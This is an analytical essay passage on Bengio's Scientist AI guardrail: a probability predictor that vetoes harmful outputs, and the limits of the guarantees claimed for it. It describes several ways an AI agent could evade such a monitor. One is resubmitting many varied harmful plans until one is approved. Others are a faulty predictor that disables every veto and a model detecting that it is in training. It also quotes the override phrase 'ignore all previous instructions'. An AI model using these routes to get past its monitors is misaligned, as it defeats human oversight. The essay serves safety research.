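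Critics can reply that the error has only moved from the inference into the model. Suppose the two-group café model is correct, but a designer uses a single product node with P(A) = 0.34 and P(B) = 0.48. This circuit gets both individual probabilities right, but it puts the chance that a tea drinker orders cake at 0.48 instead of 0.28. That answer is exact for the smaller model, so no check of the inference routine would reveal the error.

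How much this matters depends on where the circuit came from. If the designers' own model has a simple structure, like the 99 houses that share one earthquake, a small circuit can represent it without loss. If they believe a richer model and use a circuit to approximate it, the circuit's error is an inference error, and Leland and Choi's theorem applies. If they learn the circuit from data, they can calculate exactly how well it predicts new data, and they can tell that it falls short if a neural model scores better, as SEDD does on text8.

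A learned circuit is also harder to interpret than the models Russell has in mind. Zhang and colleagues call Ctrl-G's HMM a "white-box" approximation, and every number in it is a probability. But nobody assigned a meaning to its 32,768 hidden states, so no expert could dispute the probability that one state follows another.

Ctrl-G uses the circuit to enforce the rule and the neural network to write well, so it does not have to choose between a weak model and a strong one. This works when a simple program, a finite automaton, can check the rule from the text alone. In a small experiment on school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues took 293 problems for which TULU2 had not used all the numbers in the question, and made Ctrl-G include them. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3 per cent. No finite automaton can tell whether an arbitrary claim about the world is true or a plan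 is safe. To judge these, a system has to rely on its model's probabilities, and a guarantee about the form of its output does not make those probabilities more accurate.

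## Scientist AI: a safety argument that rests on an approximate posterior

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to judge whether a plan is safe by using a neural network that approximates Bayesian probabilities for statements about the world. He calls the design Scientist AI and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

### A predictor that vetoes actions

The main component is a network called the Predictor, or Q. Given a context and a statement, it returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which Q might return 0.05. A language model instead calculates how likely words are to come next, so it can give a false sentence a high probability.

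*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training Q on data that separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the data as facts, and almost everything else enters as a record that someone said it. For example, the data can include as a fact that the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but whether the Earth does so is a latent variable that Q has to infer. The training process must also ignore the effects of Q's answers on the world. Otherwise Q could learn to make its predictions come true, like a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose.

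Before the system releases an answer, a surrounding program queries Q for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55 per cent chance that it will and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer will cause harm, so the program withholds the answer. The same check can veto actions that a separate AI agent proposes. In an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio told Wiblin that this is the near-term use and that he is also working on an agent built from the same predictor.

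The veto's reliability depends on the accuracy of Q's probabilities. In this design, the correct probabilities come from an exact posterior, obtained by conditioning a prior over causal models of the world on all the training records. The prior favours models with short descriptions. Russell wants people to be able to read the model and reason about the whole system, whereas Scientist AI keeps the statements readable but uses a network to calculate the probabilities.

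### Why a network instead of MCMC

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. They argue that it is much simpler to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go take about a page of code, but computing perfect play is infeasible, and even strong play requires a large network. The equations of physics are short, but predicting the properties of molecules from them requires computationally intensive simulations.

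Averaging over theories is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. Under theory A an action is harmless, and under theory B it causes harm with probability 0.04. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, but the posterior weights them equally and puts the probability of harm at 0.02.

MCMC could in principle compute such averages, but Bengio and colleagues reject it because it can be very slow and inaccurate, particularly when a random walk has to cross between separate modes. An amortized network is fast once trained. It may also generalise from several good theories to predict where others lie, whereas a random walk has to find each one. The world model can also generate as much artificial training data as the available compute allows, so Bengio and colleagues expect the network to keep improving even when real data are scarce.

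### Generative flow networks

Such a network can be trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the joint probability, the network learns to sample from the posterior.

In the alarm model, the network would first decide whether there was a burglary and then whether there was an earthquake. It would also learn a number Z, its estimate of the evidence. Let R be the joint probability of an explanation and q the probability with which the network produces it. When only one series of steps leads to each explanation, a common training loss is

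loss = (log (Z × q / R))²

If the loss is zero for every explanation, each q equals R/Z. Since the values of q add to 1, Z must equal the sum of the values of R, which is the evidence, and q is the exact posterior. Training never has to calculate that sum directly. Suppose Z is already correct at 0.0131, but the network produces "burglary alone" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.18. The loss for that explanation is about 1.02, and training on it lowers that probability.

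Unlike training on simulated data sets, this method can use any explanations the designers choose, including ones the network would rarely propose. But the network learns only from the explanations used in training. Suppose none of them includes a burglary, and the network sets Z to 0.0107, the total for the two explanations without one. The loss is then zero for every explanation used, although the network gives a burglary a probability of 0 instead of 0.18. If "burglary alone" were added to the training while the network gave it a probability of one in a million, the loss for that explanation would be about 150.

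Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to finding every mountain in the world using only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would stop it from overlooking a known theory, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

Researchers have used GFlowNets to sample causal models from approximate posteriors, and to fine-tune language models, treating the chain of reasoning that leads to an answer as a latent variable. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the work on theories had covered only particular domains, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI. They added that no one had yet shown how the methods could scale further.

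### What the 2026 paper proves and assumes

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues specify the training objective by the properties it must have. Most importantly, its only minimum must be the exact posterior. They use "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from stated conditions, and "claim" and "assumption" for steps that rest on informal arguments:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
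| The exact posterior does not favour one future outcome over another that the prior treats identically | Proved |
| Q approaches the posterior on the queries it receives in use | Assumed |
| Confident errors become rare as training continues | Proved from the previous assumption |
| Q can replace the posterior in threshold decisions if users add a margin for error | Argued, given a bound on the error |
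| How large Q's error is after a finite amount of computation | Left to future work |
| The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities | Proved, given a limit on how much training favours such Predictors |
| This product is small | Argued informally |

### The Explainer

Averaging over all latent statements is impossible, so another network, the Explainer, proposes a few that seem relevant to a query. If the query concerns someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. Q then supplies the probabilities.

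Suppose the query is whether a new solvent damages the liver, and Q's immediate answer is 0.02. The Explainer proposes the statement "the body turns this solvent into a toxin". Q gives this a probability of 0.3. It puts the probability of liver damage at 0.2 if the statement is true and 0.01 if it is false. The average is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067

With many latent statements, there are too many combinations of truth values to list, so the Monte Carlo step draws the values at random from Q and averages the results. In the example, 1,000 draws would typically give an answer within about 0.003 of 0.067.

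More draws reduce only the sampling error. If the correct probability of the toxin statement is 0.6, the correct answer is 0.124, but the average still converges to 0.067. The Explainer might also never generate the relevant statement.

The two answers, 0.02 and 0.067, should be equal under the rules of probability, so at least one of Q's numbers must be wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise such inconsistencies. Users can then read the proposed statements and see which ones raised the estimate. But even perfectly consistent answers can be far from the posterior.

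### Confident errors and the convergence assumption

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor Q epistemically cautious if it rarely gives a probability close to 0 or 1 when the posterior probability is less extreme. With a tolerance of ρ = 0.02, Q fails on a query if it gives a probability below 0.01 when the posterior is above 0.02, or above 0.99 when the posterior is below 0.98.

The proof that training leads to caution is short. In each of these failures, Q differs from the posterior by more than 0.01. The convergence assumption is that the share of deployment queries with an error above any fixed size falls to zero as training continues, so the share of failures must also fall to zero.

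The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. As with other neural posteriors, training is not guaranteed to find the best solution, even when the objective has only one. The hardness theorems are compatible with the assumption, since it allows errors on a shrinking share of queries and the provably hard queries may be rare in use. But the theorems rule out any general proof that an efficient method will be accurate on every query.

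Caution is easier to achieve than convergence. For example, a network might be given the product of two enormous unknown primes and asked for the probability that the smaller one ends in 3. The exact posterior is 0 or 1, because the answer follows from arithmetic. A network that cannot factor the number might sensibly answer 0.25, which is far from the posterior but is not a confident error. Designers might therefore be able to build a cautious Predictor even where convergence is unrealistic, though it may not be useful, since a network that always answers 0.5 is also perfectly cautious.

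### The margin rule

To use Q for decisions, one needs to know how far its answers may be from the posterior. In a simplified version of the margin rule, a guardrail permits an action only if the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01. If Q's error is at most δ, the guardrail can certify an action when

Q's estimate + δ < 0.01

With δ = 0.02, it can't certify anything, because the posterior could be 0.02 even when Q's estimate is zero. With δ = 0.002, it can certify every action that Q rates below 0.008. Because of this margin, it would reject an action rated 0.009 even if the correct probability were 0.007.

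The logic is sound, but applying it requires a value for δ. Bengio and colleagues say that computation controls δ, but they leave measuring it to future work. In 2025, they suggested using statistical methods that estimate a predictor's errors from cases with known answers. Because those answers are outcomes rather than posterior probabilities, these methods, like calibration tests, can detect an average error over many similar actions but not the error for each one.

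One can also ask Q directly whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01. This question has a definite answer, so Q's uncertainty about it would reflect a lack of computation. But Q's answer comes from the same network and has an unknown error of its own.

The margin rule also allows exceptions, because the error bound has to hold only with high probability over the queries of interest. If the bound fails for one query in 1,000, then about ten of every 10,000 proposed actions will have errors larger than the margin.

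The guardrail in the 2026 paper is more demanding than the simplified version because it withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen amount. The log-odds of a probability p are log (p / (1 − p)), so for rare events, doubling the probability adds about 0.69. Suppose Q puts the probability of harm at 0.002 with the answer and 0.001 without it. If each number could be wrong by 0.0005, the answer might leave the risk unchanged at 0.0015 or raise it fivefold, from 0.0005 to 0.0025. For rare catastrophes, the rule therefore needs a small relative error, which is hard to guarantee even before anyone observes data.

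### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a network that misleads its users. For a specified harm, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior.

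They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss. Two quantities then matter. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' weights are random, before training. C is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof averages over the bands. The dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average is too. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

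These figures are invented, because nobody can compute C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

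They point out that the theorem does not assume independence, but the number in the illustration depends on it completely. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 fails to learn that emotional dependence on a chatbot can be harmful. It might then misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. If so, R would be at least about 10^−4, nearly 20,000 orders of magnitude larger than in the illustration. Earlier sections give many examples of single faults that affect many answers, such as a missed mode or a summary network that discards information about one parameter.

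Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute a claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. They acknowledge that finding none would not prove the claim. Direct sampling would be especially difficult for the bands that matter most, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

Readers who reject the argument about C can rely on a simpler result: in the limit of unlimited training, the guarded Predictor becomes as safe as a guarded exact posterior. This result also requires convergence, and it assumes that the exact posterior would itself be safe enough. That assumption could fail if many individually acceptable answers add up to a large risk, or if the training data does not contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

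### The appeal to unlimited computation

Bengio and colleagues themselves ask why anyone should trust a system that approximates a posterior nobody can compute. They answer that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of sufficient data and computation. Until then, they say, users should allow a margin for error, and the system should abstain when it is very uncertain.

This reply would justify MCMC equally well, since an MCMC walk also reaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Under standard conditions, this is a theorem rather than an assumption. Bengio and colleagues rejected MCMC because of how it behaves in the time available. By the same standard, the case for Q depends on its error after a realistic amount of training, which they have not measured.

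Reducing that error may also take a lot of computation. Cutting the sampling error in the Explainer's average from 0.02 to 0.002 takes about 100 times as many draws. No comparable rule relates computation to accuracy for errors in Q's own probabilities. The 2025 paper notes that computation is the only limit on such training, but the hardness theorems suggest that the computation needed for some queries grows exponentially.

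Abstention helps only when the system can detect that its error may be large, and an overconfident network gives no sign of this. Abstaining may also cause harm, for example if the guardrail blocks an emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe and say that other situations need a separate analysis.

The reply is stronger for restricted sets of queries. If a query concerns a small causal model with low treewidth, a program can compute the exact answer and compare it with Q's. Variational intervals could also provide a valid margin for some models. Bengio and colleagues do not propose such a restriction, and it would reduce the range of actions the guardrail could certify.

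### Errors without a motive

They also reply that approximation error alone does not push a system towards harm. A network with too little computing power makes mistakes, but those mistakes don't give it a goal, and random mistakes seldom combine into a complicated plan.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Q itself will scheme. But a guardrail can also fail without scheming. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument, though anyone who relies on the guardrail has to worry about that harm too.

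The log-odds rule makes one simple fault especially dangerous. Suppose a Predictor has learned chemistry well but always gives the general rate of poisoning, say 0.001, when asked about harm. It returns 0.001 whether or not the toxin answer is released, so the log-odds do not change and the system releases the answer. A neural posterior that ignores its data and returns the prior has the same fault. This fault disables every veto without requiring a plan or coordination between separate errors. Training must include enough questions about harm under this design, which should make the fault less likely. But if releasing an answer rarely affects the probability of harm, a network can do well on most of those questions without learning to recognize the cases where it does.

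A further problem is that an AI agent monitored by the guardrail may have goals. Suppose Q wrongly approves one in 1,000 versions of a harmful plan, more or less at random. An agent that submits 1,000 independently varied versions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Even though Q's errors are random, the agent's search selects the ones that serve its goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues recognised a similar effect inside the system, where optimisation against an imperfect world model finds "false treasures" that do not exist. They also said that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

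LawZero expects some familiar attacks to be less effective. If a text contains "ignore all previous instructions", Q treats this only as a record that someone wrote those words. That may well prevent an attacker from giving Q orders, but an agent could still search for a plan that Q misjudges. The 2026 paper's guarantees do not cover adversarial queries.

### Beliefs that the Explainer cannot express

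Q's network may also contain information that its answers do not include. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer addresses part of this problem, because its statements are in ordinary language and their probabilities contribute to the final answer. If Q gives a high probability to the hypothesis that a hidden malicious agent caused some events, that hypothesis should appear among the explanations.

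Bengio and colleagues concede that this covers only what the network can put into words. A process within the weights could influence answers about safety while the explanations remain plausible. They reply that such a process would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training should penalise and which the theorem includes among the dangerous cases.

The penalty could be very small. Suppose the queries that matter for one harmful plan carry one millionth of the weight in the training objective, and each error on them adds 5 to the loss. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. A training process with random fluctuations might not correct such an error. The error may still be unlikely, but the argument for that then rests mostly on the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare.

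The written explanations also do not fully account for the numbers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected the most precise answers to remain generally uninterpretable, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain why. They want to let users ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but each one would contain further probabilities from Q.

### Importance weights with a learned world model

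Astronomers calculate the likelihood from a separate physical model, so DINGO's importance weights can correct a network that nobody understands. Scientist AI could use the same method if it had a joint density that did not depend on Q.

If a theory is a program that specifies every relevant variable, its prior follows from the program's length and its likelihood from the program's stated probabilities, so the system could weight each theory the network proposes. If the theory has hidden variables, the system could simulate them and average the likelihoods. The average would be noisy but correct in expectation, so the weighted answer would still converge to the posterior with enough samples.

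A theory of the world at large will usually describe only some of the variables. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues therefore suggested that the inference machine might estimate the likelihoods itself. The weights would then contain the network's own errors. Theories A and B, for example, have equal priors and explain the data equally well. If both likelihoods are 0.02 but the network estimates B's as 0.002, the weights give B a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.5. Since B predicts harm with probability 0.04, the estimated risk falls from 0.02 to about 0.0036, and the action passes a guardrail that accepts anything below 0.008. If the network also proposes the theories in these proportions, the sampling efficiency is 100 per cent, so the usual check does not detect the error.

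Bengio and colleagues expect errors of this kind when inference under a theory takes a lot of computation. They see this as an advantage, because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of quantum equations it cannot solve. But the same bias could make it give too little weight to a detailed theory that is the only one to predict a particular accident.

Even with correct likelihoods, the weights would cover only the theories that the world model proposes and would not show whether the prior was sensible. They could certify part of the calculation, mainly in domains where people have already written down a complete model.

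### Published criticism and experiments

Most public criticism has concerned other parts of the design. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 paper, argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building a dangerous agent. It also argues that nobody can learn causes without acting on the world, and that a formal language for describing reality may be impossible to construct. The 2026 design mostly avoids the last problem by using statements in natural language.

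The objection about causes is partly right. Without experiments or causal assumptions, data may fit opposite causal explanations equally well, as with the hospital records in the section on TabPFN. An accurate posterior would remain uncertain between them, so the lack of experiments would make the system less useful but not dishonest. One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easily available, such as the assumption that causes generally precede effects. The 2026 paper also allows people or other software to run experiments and add the results to the data for a later training run.

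Wiblin reports that some critics think the approach may be less technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late to matter. When he interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while a model at the scale of the leading AI companies' would cost billions. Bengio thinks the design can reuse much of the data and many of the techniques of current systems, and might even be more capable than they are. He told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power.

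The experimental evidence so far bears only indirectly on Q. In one study by researchers at LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their internal activations, and could often identify exactly which sentence was affected. One of the two types of disturbance resembled a technique used only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise that it was being trained. Such recognition may complicate the 2026 paper's proposal to add noise during training to make training less likely to concentrate on dangerous Predictors.

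Bengio and colleagues list several tests for a working Predictor. Testers could check whether its answers stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". To measure the error used in the margin rule, they could train a small Predictor on an artificial world whose exact posterior is computable.
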